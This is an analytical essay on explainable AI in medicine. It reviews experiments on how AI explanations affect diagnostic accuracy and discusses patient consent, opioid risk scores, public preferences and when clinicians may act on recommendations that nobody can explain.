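*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with and without medical knowledge. In the first of its two experiments, 623 lay people each judged whether the skin marks in 12 photographs were harmless moles or melanomas. The AI was right about ten of the 12. All participants saw its prediction and stated confidence, and some also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by an LLM.

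| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| The same, with a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| The same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| The same, with an LLM's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every explanation that increased the gain from correct AI predictions also increased the loss from wrong ones. The LLM's explanations raised overall accuracy the most because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the prediction was correct and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, so they would raise average accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who reported only overall accuracy could claim that explanations help people without revealing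 that they also made people worse at spotting errors.

A separate image classifier made the prediction, and the LLM then wrote a justification to fit it, so the LLM could not have been reporting the classifier's reasons. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, the LLM wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This is a standard sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular, so a lay person had little chance of recognizing that the sign was not enough to diagnose melanoma.

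In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians tried to name the skin disease in a photograph. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases, and AI help raised this by about 21.5 percentage points. They improved most when shown only the AI's prediction and confidence score. According to Xu and colleagues, experienced physicians who read the LLM's explanations improved whether the AI was right or wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, is more cautious, reporting that with training the influence of a persuasive explanation fades "sharply, though not completely".

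Medical training probably helps people judge an explanation, but this comparison makes the benefit look larger than it is. The lay people chose between two answers and started at about 70% accuracy, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy a lot. The physicians had to name one disease among hundreds and were usually wrong at first, so wrong advice could not lower theirs much. They may even have improved by looking at the photograph a second time.

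### Should a model's reasoning be hidden?

Lack and colleagues recommend against asking models to give users reasons for their outputs, and want training courses to warn against it too. They argue that people normally learn whether to trust a machine by using it. Someone whose washing machine shows the wrong finishing time will notice within a few washes and stop relying on it. A chatbot's answers are harder to check, and phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make its text resemble that of a person thinking aloud, which leads users to see the system as a thinker. In their view, this makes deference possible but does not cause it alone, since nobody defers to every thinker. People's belief that AI is more objective or intelligent than they are then gives them a reason to defer.

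They also worry that users will see one impressive answer and assume the system is competent at other tasks. They cite research in which an explanation with random content still increased trust. They argue that an explanation cannot serve the purposes for which ethicists demanded it, such as informed consent and accountability, unless it describes how the output arose.

The argument makes a claim about what written reasoning is and a prediction about how readers respond to it. The evidence for the claim is good. Xu and colleagues' LLM explained another program's predictions fluently, and the lay people who read its text were misled more than anyone else, so the argument's prediction about readers also held for lay people.

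Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the AI's reasoning as with no explanation, and followed right ones slightly more often. Radiologists may respond differently from lay people because they can check the reasoning. A radiologist who reads that a mass has a calcified rim can look for the rim, whereas a lay person cannot easily judge whether a mole is irregular enough to worry about. Hiding the reasoning would remove that check. Lack and colleagues' advice to hide it seems sound for users who cannot check what they read, but too broad if it also covers those who can.

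A study of citations suggests, though, that being able to check the reasons for a recommendation doesn't guarantee that physicians can tell whether it is right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) describe CORA, a system they built to search guidelines, textbooks and case reports and link its answers to the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw CORA's answer to each question, judged whether each cited source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

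When CORA was right and physicians had been wrong, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34% of the time if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and physicians had been right, they kept their answer 92% of the time if they thought no source supported CORA's, but 35% of the time if they thought one did, giving up a correct answer in 15 of those 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues call this a safety risk.

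Yet CORA was also more likely to be right when its answer had apparent support. Among the cases in which only CORA or only the physician was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 with apparent support (84%) and in 50 of the 75 without it (67%). The physicians ended up right in 101 and 40, respectively. They would have done better in both groups by always adopting CORA's answer, so their willingness to follow a supported answer was reasonable on average, even though it led to some bad mistakes. Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random, however, and a physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, despite instructions to judge them independently.

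### Other ways to help physicians catch errors

Some philosophers would rather replace opaque systems than explain them. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) compares post hoc explanations, reliabilism and models that are interpretable by design, and considers the last the most promising. The explanation of an interpretable model's recommendation describes how the model actually produced it.

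An interpretable model does not ensure that a physician will notice when its calculation goes wrong. The glaucoma scorecard was interpretable, yet more optometrists followed its wrong advice than followed an unexplained wrong prediction. In an experiment on apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Simplifying a model can also make it less accurate. The loss was between 3.1 and 5 percentage points for the simplified tool in *OCT-based diagnosis of glaucoma and glaucoma stages using explainable machine learning*.

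In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a system that charts a patient's risk over time and lets them explore the factors behind it. The clinicians found the work less demanding and became more confident, but their accuracy did not change, so some of their new confidence may have been unwarranted. Senior clinicians did use the charts to challenge the system's conclusions, as its designers had hoped.

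A system could instead display how uncertain it is, but the evidence on whether this helps is unclear. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiment did best with a prediction and a confidence score, but no group saw a prediction without a score, so the experiment can't show how much the score contributed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and a display of uncertainty, while recording when physicians override the system. This comparison would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the uncertainty display.

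A system that abstains gives no recommendation when it is too uncertain. This keeps users from following wrong advice, but it also withholds some right advice. The lay people's results show roughly when abstaining is worthwhile. An unexplained prediction helped them by 8.6 points when it was right and hurt them by 14.6 when it was wrong, so it did more harm than good on average when the AI had less than about a 63% chance of being right (14.6 / (8.6 + 14.6)). The threshold would be different for physicians, and the system would have to be well calibrated to identify which cases fall below it.

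Another option is to have the physician record her own judgement before she sees the output, as Kempt and Nagel proposed. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, both lay people and physicians did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. This is the most direct evidence that any of these measures protects physicians against a system's errors. But the protection is incomplete. All of Chanda and colleagues' physicians answered first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

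Physicians who answer first may also be less open to right advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterwards. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked with it in sequence. A hospital might therefore ask physicians to record their judgement first where following a wrong recommendation would be dangerous, but not where missing a diagnosis is the greater worry.

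Training is the cheapest and least tested measure. The trial in Pakistan could not show whether the physicians' AI course had protected them against wrong recommendations. General warnings that AI makes mistakes may be too vague to help. A course could show radiologists a particular system's past errors, with and without its explanations. It could then test whether they reject similar errors on new scans without also rejecting more correct results.

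### Can she pass the reason on?

Suppose the chest physician's system explains in writing that the spot in the teacher's lung has a spiky edge. She had taken the spot for a scar, but she looks again, sees the edge and changes her mind. She can show the teacher the edge on the scan and tell him that spiky edges are more common in cancers than in scars. As with Chan's spelling checker, it does not matter how the system arrived at its suggestion. She would be mistaken only if she told him that the system had classified the spot as cancer because of the edge.

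If she looks again and cannot tell whether the edge is spiky, she has no such reason. Following the system may still be sensible because of its record, and she can tell the teacher about that record, but repeating the written explanation would give him a false impression of what she knows. Funer's objection then applies as it would to an unexplained output, and the problem may be harder to notice because the teacher hears what sounds like a medical reason.

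The experiments do not show which of these situations is more common. Spitzer and colleagues recorded whether the radiologists' diagnoses were right, but did not ask them to defend a diagnosis. Some radiologists who accepted a correct answer may have confirmed what the text described, and others may simply have found the text convincing, but both would count as successes.

Other explanations give a physician less to pass on. A heat map shows her where to look, so any reason she gives has to come from what she finds there. A feature ranking lets her tell a patient that his eye pressure raised his score more than his age did, but not whether the model was right to weigh them that way. A citation is easier to share because a patient or colleague can read the source, but even a genuine guideline may not fit the patient.

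A measure can also improve decisions without supplying reasons. When a system abstains, the physician has to rely on her own reasons, which she can explain to the patient. If she records her judgement before seeing the AI's output and then changes her diagnosis, she can compare the two and say what changed her mind. Researchers could test whether an explanation has given her a reason by asking her to justify the diagnosis to a colleague who has seen the scan but not the AI's output. The colleague would then check whether the findings she names are on the scan.

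## What do patients need to be told, and what do they accept as a good reason?

Most patients cannot check a physician's findings against a scan, as a colleague can, and many want to know something else. A patient who asks "why?" about advice based partly on an AI system may want to know how the system reached its output, why the physician trusts it, or why the advice suits his own aims. The system's opacity only prevents the physician from answering the first of these questions.

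Suppose a tenor has a lump in his thyroid, and a biopsy was inconclusive. An opaque AI system uses his scans, blood tests and biopsy to estimate a 4% chance that the lump is cancer. A surgeon could remove the lump, but the operation sometimes damages a nerve that moves the vocal cords. His physician suggests another scan in six months instead.

The tenor asks why he should believe the 4%. His physician tells him that researchers tested the system on 3,000 patients with inconclusive biopsies, some of them at her hospital, and that about 4% of the patients with estimates like his turned out to have cancer. He asks why she would rather wait than operate. She reminds him that he could not work if surgery left him hoarse, and explains that most thyroid cancers grow slowly and that a surgeon could still operate if the lump grew. She adds that someone who would lie awake over a 4% risk might reasonably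 choose surgery now. He can question all of this even though neither of them knows how the system arrived at 4%.

The conversation goes less well if he says that his father and sister had thyroid cancer and asks whether the estimate reflects that. If the system does not take family history as an input, the physician can tell him that his risk may be higher, but not by how much. If it does, she cannot tell him how the system used it. Her other answers also become weaker, because the test results may not apply to someone with his family history, and waiting may suit him at a risk of 4% but not at 20%.

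### Can a patient defer and still decide for himself?

Even when a physician answers well, her patient has to take much of what she says on trust. In *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy*, Brown (2025) asks whether this threatens the patient's autonomy, meaning his ability to choose his own actions in line with his values.

Brown argues that deferring to a physician does not by itself undermine a patient's autonomy. A patient with false beliefs about a treatment cannot tell whether it serves his values, so he can become more autonomous by learning from someone who knows more. Autonomy also doesn't require independence from other people. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin pointed out that if it did, it would be incompatible with loyalty and love. A patient can also treat an expert's word as evidence, asking whether the physician is competent, careful and well-meaning, and stop relying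 on her if she is not.

Brown thinks patients often overestimate medical expertise. In studies she cites, between 28% and 40% of doctors answered at least one of three simple questions about numbers incorrectly, and many could not work out what a positive screening test meant. Medical research tends to exaggerate the benefits of treatments, and a physician may be more or less willing to take risks than her patient. A patient who doesn't know these things gives her advice too much weight. Knowing them makes him more autonomous, but he may still have little choice, because the physician probably knows more than he does, he needs confidence to go against her advice, and he may not find anyone to provide the treatment he prefers.

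Both problems can arise with AI. The tenor would overestimate his physician's expertise if he thought she had worked out the 4% herself. Even if he understood where it came from, he would have little real choice if every surgeon refused to operate on patients with low estimates.

### Does consent require disclosing the use of AI?

Brown uses the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's idea that some beliefs are "decisionally necessary". A man who agrees to a vasectomy must know that it will make him infertile, but he does not need to know how the body produces sperm. By the same standard, the tenor must know that the lump could be cancer, roughly how likely that is, and what surgery might do to his voice. He does not need to know the network's calculations. It is less clear whether he needs to know that his physician used AI at all.

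One argument for telling patients that AI was used draws on a British case from 2015, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire*. An obstetrician did not warn a pregnant woman that her baby's shoulders might get stuck during birth, because she expected the woman to then prefer a caesarean section and did not think that was in the woman's interest. The shoulders got stuck, and the baby was deprived of oxygen and developed cerebral palsy. The court ruled that doctors must tell patients about risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant. The ruling was about the risks of treatment, not software, but a physician who hides her use of AI because the patient might object has a similar motive to the obstetrician's.

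*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) gives other reasons for openness. People may find a life-changing diagnosis easier to cope with if they understand how it came about, and they can protect themselves against discrimination or unreasonable risks. Neither is possible if they don't know their physician used an AI system.

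There are also good arguments against a general duty to disclose. Physicians do not normally list the textbooks, calculators and colleagues they consulted. Brown warns that doctors who fear breaking disclosure rules may resort to "information dumping", which leaves patients unable to tell what is relevant. A consent form stating that the hospital uses AI would give the tenor no information he could use to decide, and might put him off good advice. If the advice turned out badly, the hospital could point to his signature, even though he had no way to assess the risk.

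These objections are stronger against routine notices than against telling a patient when the system made a difference. Brown's account suggests how to decide when to tell patients, because it treats false beliefs about expertise as a threat to autonomy. If a physician used software to find a lump and then confirmed it herself, her patient loses little by not knowing about the software. But if the tenor's physician would have recommended surgery without the 4% estimate, he should know that her advice depends on it, or he will credit her with reasons she does not have. If he asks whether she used AI, she should tell him, even if she shares some physicians' legal worries about leaving a record of its use.

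This standard also applies outside AI. If a patient's decision depended on the risk of nerve damage, a physician who quoted that risk from memory would have to say so. Brown would probably accept this, since she wants both physicians and patients to be more realistic about medical expertise.

### When a score outweighs the patient's word

In the tenor's case, the physician listens to what the patient knows about himself. *Automated opioid risk scores* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses a case, taken from the journalist Maia Szalavitz, in which this did not happen. A woman called Kathryn had endometriosis, which caused her severe abdominal pain. A hospital gave her opioids, a group of strong painkillers, but discharged her a few days later, still unwell and without an explanation. Her gynaecologist stopped treating her. American physicians and pharmacists use a commercial program, NarxCare, to judge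 a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Nobody had told Kathryn that the program was involved or that it had given her a very high score. The score was apparently high because she had sick pets that needed strong medicines.

Pozzi analyses the case using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people in their capacity as knowers. One form is testimonial injustice, in which a listener gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice. In her dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024), she argues that physicians treat the scores as "markers of trustworthiness" when deciding whether to believe a patient. This is most harmful when a patient reports pain that no scan or blood test can confirm, because the physician has little evidence besides the patient's word.

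Pozzi cites interviews with physicians, one of whom kept the reports secret from patients as far as possible. Another left the room to look up the report, and might then confront patients who seemed to be lying and refuse them a prescription. A patient cannot correct a score she does not know about. If her physician confronts her with it, she can reply, but he already doubts her honesty.

Pozzi's 2023 paper focuses on another form, hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an experience or make others understand it. She argues that the program imposes its own meaning of "addiction" on patients and physicians. Her account fits Kathryn's discharge, when Kathryn had no idea what was happening to her. It fits her later situation less well, because she had worked out why her score was high but still could not get her record cleared or find a physician willing to prescribe what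 she needed.

Physicians cannot believe every patient who asks for opioids, because some people who misuse them will deny it. Pozzi accepts that a physician may discount a patient's account for good reasons. NarxCare's manufacturer states that its scores should support medical decisions, not replace them. But physicians who prescribe opioids to patients with high scores risk being labelled overprescribers, and some could lose their licences, so they have a strong incentive to follow the score.

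Whether the score is a good reason for doubt depends partly on how well it works. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026) examines a technical document that the manufacturer released in 2023. The document describes a basic logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. A person could follow this calculation, so the program's opacity seems to come mostly from secrecy. The factors Wang and colleagues list include the dose and the number of prescribers and pharmacies, but not a history of sexual abuse or the distance a patient travels, both of which Pozzi mentions. The company may, however, use factors it has not published.

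Wang and colleagues then built their own versions of the model from Californian prescription records and American insurance claims. Between 1% and 32% of the patients these versions flagged had the predicted outcome, compared with the 75% that the manufacturer reported. The data and outcomes were different, so this does not show that the manufacturer's figure is wrong, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that it is. But even at 75%, one flagged patient in four was a false alarm. The manufacturer also trained its model on people who died of accidental overdoses, so a physician who takes a high score as a sign that her patient is lying is using the score for a purpose nobody designed it for.

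Similar conflicts could arise elsewhere in medicine. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who goes to a psychiatric emergency department with distressing suicidal thoughts. Because of an earlier diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, a model predicts that he does not need urgent care, and he is sent back to his usual clinic. A clinician should assess him before making that decision, even though emergency care may not be the best option for him.

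The tenor did not need to know how the system reached its estimate, partly because his physician did not use the estimate to judge his honesty. Kathryn needed to know that a score existed and which prescriptions it counted, and she needed someone with the power to correct it.

### What citizens' juries chose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two citizens' juries that considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, and each had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing the evidence, then voted on which of three systems people should use in each of four scenarios.

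| Scenario | Less accurate than experts, full explanation | As accurate as experts, partial explanation | More accurate than experts, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Selecting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a kidney match to a lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". Jurors also pointed out that doctors today do not usually tell stroke patients how they reached the diagnosis. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations that would help a rejected applicant or an offender do better in future.

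Some of the jurors who preferred a partial explanation in the medical scenarios hoped that the explanation would help patients avoid another stroke or improve their chances of getting a kidney. How to do either is a question about the patient's health, and a physician could often answer it without knowing how the system works. Jurors also expected physicians to tell patients about a kidney match and answer their questions, even if the system gave no explanation.

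The jurors' preference for accuracy contrasts with an earlier survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. But the survey did not ask them to give up any accuracy for explainability. Physicians may also value explanations more than jurors do because they have to answer for the decision.

### What people chose in Denmark and Singapore

Ploug and colleagues used a different method, a choice experiment. They showed 1,027 Danish adults sets of three imaginary hospital AI systems and asked them to choose one or none, 12 times in all. The systems differed in six features. From the choices, Ploug and colleagues estimated how much weight each feature carried:

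- whether the physician or the system was responsible for the final decision: 46.8%
- how far anyone could explain the decision: 27.3%
- whether anyone had tested the system for discrimination: 14.8%
- how well the system performed compared with a physician: 6.6%
- whether it made diagnoses or planned treatment: 3.0%
- how severe the diseases were: 1.5%

The low weight Danes gave to accuracy may reflect the range of options offered, since weights in such an experiment depend on that range. Every system in the survey performed at least as well as a physician, so respondents never had to accept worse care in return for an explanation. Ploug and colleagues acknowledge that performance would probably have carried a different weight if they had included worse systems. The options for responsibility differed much more, since respondents had to choose between a physician and a machine.

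Ploug and colleagues also estimated how attractive each option was, with higher numbers for more attractive ones. Adding these numbers gives a rough prediction of which system an average respondent would prefer:

| System | Explanation | Performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As explainable as a physician's decision, equally good | 1.106 | −0.319 | 0.787 |
| Less explainable than a physician's decision, equally good | −0.270 | −0.319 | −0.589 |
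| No explanation, significantly better | −0.836 | 0.267 | −0.569 |

An average Danish respondent would give up a significant improvement in performance to get an explanation as good as a physician's. The British jurors couldn't make that trade, because the only system they were offered that matched human experts came with a partial explanation. The closest Danish comparison is between the last two rows, which are practically tied, whereas the jurors preferred the unexplained system by 31 votes to 5 and 33 to 2. The different options therefore explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The jurors had also spent five days on the question and heard from a patient waiting for a kidney, and a wrong decision in their medical scenarios could plainly kill a patient.

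The same calculation shows how much respondents wanted a physician to be responsible. An unexplained system scores 1.064 if the physician is responsible (−0.836 + 1.900), while a system as explainable as a physician scores −0.794 if the system itself is responsible (1.106 − 1.900). Most respondents would apparently accept an unexplained output if a physician took responsibility for it. Funer would say that a physician cannot take responsibility for such an output, but she could at least take responsibility for relying on a well-tested system.

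Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore in 2023. Responsibility again had the most weight (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%) and testing for discrimination (15.9%). Performance had a weight of about 9%, but again none of the systems people chose between was worse than a doctor. Severity of illness mattered more than in Denmark, at about 11%. The similar results suggest that the Danish findings are not peculiar to Denmark, although the similarity could also come from the shared design.

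### Does using AI make a professional look less competent?

Physicians may worry that patients will think less of them if they disclose using AI. According to earlier research reviewed by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), people can see the use of AI as sensible help or as a sign of laziness or incompetence.

Kim and colleagues asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in a deep vein. Each watched a video of a technician who worked without AI, asked an AI system for help, or had an AI system monitoring the scan throughout. In some videos the technician made a mistake and corrected it, but the scan always succeeded. Participants rated the technician as more expert when the AI monitored the scan than when the technician asked it for help or worked without it. Mistakes lowered their opinion of the technician even when the AI helped correct them, but had comparatively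 little effect on their trust in the AI.

How a physician uses AI may therefore affect her patient's trust as much as whether she uses it. A patient might see an automatic check as a normal safeguard, but a request for help as a sign that the physician is unsure. However, the experiment involved a technician performing a scan, and people may not judge a physician giving advice in the same way. The experiment also did not test which reasons participants would accept for following a recommendation.

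Interviews with patients address medical care more directly, but they involve few people. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, a population survey experiment from 2025, summarises two such studies. Twenty patients who had knee replacements wanted AI to tell them about their personal risks, but they also wanted to make their own decisions and saw AI as a partner to their clinicians. Ten patients in northern Denmark were positive about AI in general practice as long as it supported their doctors rather than replacing them. These answers are consistent with the importance that survey respondents placed on a responsible physician.

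### Why choices in a survey may not predict choices in care

The organisers had told the jurors that the unexplained system was more accurate. Patients seldom have such a guarantee, so when they ask for reasons, they may be trying to find out whether the advice is accurate. Someone can choose an unexplained system in a survey, where its accuracy is certain, and still question a physician about one in a clinic without being inconsistent.

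The scenarios also assumed that people had to give up accuracy to get explanations, which van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge is not always true.

People in a survey may also imagine that the decision goes well for them. The juror's lottery comparison describes a patient who gets a kidney. A patient who is still waiting might want to know why someone else came first, and a patient whose transplant failed might want to know whether the match was a mistake. Another juror said that an explanation matters only when something goes wrong and there is an inquiry. If so, patients cannot tell in advance whether they will need an explanation. Kathryn might have voted for the more accurate system before it gave her a high score.

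Respondents in the Danish survey slightly preferred AI for diagnosis to AI for treatment, but the distinction carried only 3.0% of the weight there and about 5% in Singapore. These low weights do not show that patients need the same reasons for both. The surveys mentioned treatment only in general terms, so respondents had no specific side effects or disruptions to their plans to consider. The juries' medical scenarios also left little room for conflicting aims, because almost everyone wants a correct stroke diagnosis and a working kidney.

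Pozzi's dissertation describes a patient for whom a system recommends chemotherapy. The treatment would involve a blood transfusion, which goes against the patient's values. Chemotherapy may be the best treatment for the disease and still be wrong for this patient. If the system cannot take into account the patient's refusal of a transfusion, it will keep recommending chemotherapy, so Pozzi wants designers to build systems that can include patients' values.

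In her example, she assumes that the physician does not look for an alternative, though most physicians would. But a physician who had relied on the system to compare the treatments might not know which was the next best.

### Do patients' preferences settle the matter?

Van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a rule entitling people to an explanation of every AI decision may go against their preferences and interests. They want policy to differ between medicine and other fields. Ploug and colleagues conclude that policy should give priority to systems that are explainable and tested for discrimination, with physicians responsible for decisions. Both groups base their advice on public preferences but recommend different policies, so a government that relied on preferences alone would reach a different answer depending on which study it used.

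These preferences deserve serious consideration because patients bear the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. If most patients care more about accuracy than about explanations, a hospital needs a strong argument for choosing a less accurate system on their behalf.

But a majority cannot waive an explanation for everyone else. In the stroke scenario, 10 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a patient to receive one. A physician advising one patient can ask what he wants to know rather than follow the average. If he has no interest in the validation study, she can spend the consultation on his voice.

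Preferences also cannot make a system reliable. The tenor may say that he trusts his physician and does not want to hear about any tests, and she can respect that, but she still needs evidence that an estimate of 4% is accurate for patients like him. A vote in favour of accurate opioid scores would not have given Kathryn's physicians a good reason to disbelieve her either, because whether she was misusing opioids did not depend on what other people preferred.

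## When may a physician act on a recommendation that nobody can explain?

In *Accuracy and Interpretability*, Funer proposes that the more a decision depends on a patient's values and affects the patient's life, the more insight patient and physician need into how a recommendation arose. Opaque systems may support decisions that rest mostly on statistics and whose aims nobody disputes, such as detecting skin cancer, reading scans, and choosing where to cut once patient and surgeon have agreed on an operation. Funer wants far more insight for decisions such as whether to attempt resuscitation.

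For Funer, how much explanation a decision needs depends on several factors, including its risks, the alternatives, and whether it can be reversed. He does not rank these factors, and he admits that people disagree about the value judgements contained even in words such as "health". The philosopher Scott Robbins takes the stricter view that machine learning should never make a decision that requires an explanation. Funer prefers to treat the need for explanation as a matter of degree, partly because an emergency or a lack of alternatives may justify following an opaque recommendation.

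### A screening mammogram

Almost all women who attend breast screening want the same thing from it, so reading mammograms falls at the lenient end of the scale. The Swedish MASAI trial tested an opaque system for this task. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

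*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and physicians diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, which was its aim, but it did not show that AI lowered the rate, because the confidence interval includes 1.

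Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and 44% less reading for radiologists using AI. These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening therefore found about 76 more cancers with AI, but only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the other additional cancers found at screening might have become dangerous later, and some might never have caused symptoms.

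This use fits Funer's rule well. A radiologist can examine a marked area and defend her report with what she sees there. She cannot explain why a woman's score was 6, but the score only determines whether a colleague also reads the mammogram. Someone had to decide how much radiologist time a second reading is worth, and a screening programme can disclose that decision without explaining the software.

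### A mole that no dermatologist sees

Funer also accepts opaque systems for detecting skin cancer, but he assumes that a physician will interpret the output. In England, a system called DERM can work without a physician interpreting its output. After a GP refers a patient for suspected skin cancer, staff photograph the mole or other lesion through a magnifying lens. If DERM classifies it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent queue with advice on what to watch for. If DERM suspects cancer or a precancerous condition, a dermatologist reviews the case.

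The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the English health service on treatments and technologies, allows this for three years while the manufacturer collects more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) sets several conditions:

- Hospitals may use DERM only for adults, within services where dermatologists already assess photographs remotely.
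- A healthcare professional must review the result for anyone with black or brown skin.
- Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy and have further safeguards where necessary, such as a professional's review.
- Patients must give informed consent.

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that a hospital new to DERM should consider having a clinician check the tool's results at first. The recommendations were still in effect when NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026.

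The condition about skin colour is there because evidence on people with black or brown skin is limited. One of the main studies included no people with black skin, and in another they made up 1% of participants. The manufacturer's data showed no missed cancers in people with black or brown skin, but NICE considered the numbers too small to rely on.

For patients in general, NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do. In one study, DERM detected 94% of cancers, compared with 97% for dermatologists assessing photographs. In another, it detected 96%, compared with 93.8% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Neither study tested whether DERM and the dermatologists were equivalent.

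Suppose GPs refer 1,000 people whose lesions DERM can assess, and 60 of them, the usual proportion, have skin cancer. With a sensitivity of 95%, DERM would classify three of the cancers as benign. If its specificity were 42%, the figure in the manufacturer's economic model, it would also clear about 395 of the other 940 people. A person cleared by DERM would then have less than a 1% chance of having skin cancer.

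According to NICE's external assessors, having a professional review DERM's results might raise sensitivity to about 98% and leave one missed cancer instead of three. But at two hospital trusts, reviewers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. Review would therefore keep many more people in the urgent queue and leave dermatologists less time for patients with painful conditions such as severe psoriasis.

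The parts of Funer's rule can conflict, as they do with DERM. The patient's values matter little because everyone wants the right diagnosis, but a missed melanoma can kill him. NICE addresses this danger by requiring checks and further evidence, without requiring that anyone be able to explain DERM's classifications. That seems reasonable, though a patient discharged by DERM has no physician to ask about the result. Some patients told evaluators that a professional's review was important to them.

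### Cancer treatment and resuscitation

The watchmaker's chemotherapy falls much higher on the scale, because it could leave him unable to use his fingers. Under Funer's rule, his oncologist should not adopt an opaque recommendation without seeing which aims and risks it reflects. She could still use an opaque program for narrower questions. His surgeon, for example, might have used one to choose between two incisions, since both served the same purpose.

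Even the choice of incision can depend on what the patient values. A man who lifts heavy loads for a living may accept a longer operation if it makes a hernia less likely. After sorting decisions by type, the physician therefore still has to ask whether this patient cares about something that most patients do not.

Decisions about resuscitation depend on values even more. Suppose a physician needs to discuss with a hospital patient who has severe heart failure whether staff should try to restart his heart if it stops. An opaque system estimates a 6% chance that he would survive and go home. One person would take that chance to meet a grandchild, while another would refuse because he dreads dying in intensive care. If the system displayed only "do not resuscitate", the patient could not tell which of these attitudes the recommendation reflected.

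The 6% may also be misleading. If hospitals in the past rarely tried to resuscitate patients like him, or gave up early, the system would have learned that such patients die. One physician quoted in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) worried about this kind of "self-fulfilling prophecy". An interpretable model trained on the same records would have the same fault. To find it, someone would have to examine how physicians treated the patients in those records, so understanding the data may matter more here than understanding the calculation.

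### When waiting for reasons is dangerous

Funer's rule is hardest to apply when a decision is grave and urgent and the opaque system is clearly better than the physician. Suppose an unconscious cyclist arrives at a trauma unit. An opaque system diagnoses internal bleeding from his vital signs and recommends immediate surgery, but his surgeon doubts it. In trials on similar patients, the system was right 95% of the time and surgeons were right 80% of the time. Surgeons who followed the system would therefore make 150 fewer mistakes per 1,000 such decisions than if they relied on their own judgement.

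Surgery is risky and irreversible, so the rule seems to require a great deal of insight. If the surgeon rejected the system because she lacked that insight, patients would suffer 150 additional mistakes. Funer's exception for emergencies avoids this result, but lack of time cannot be the whole reason for the exception. If she had two hours and no better test, ignoring the system would be just as harmful.

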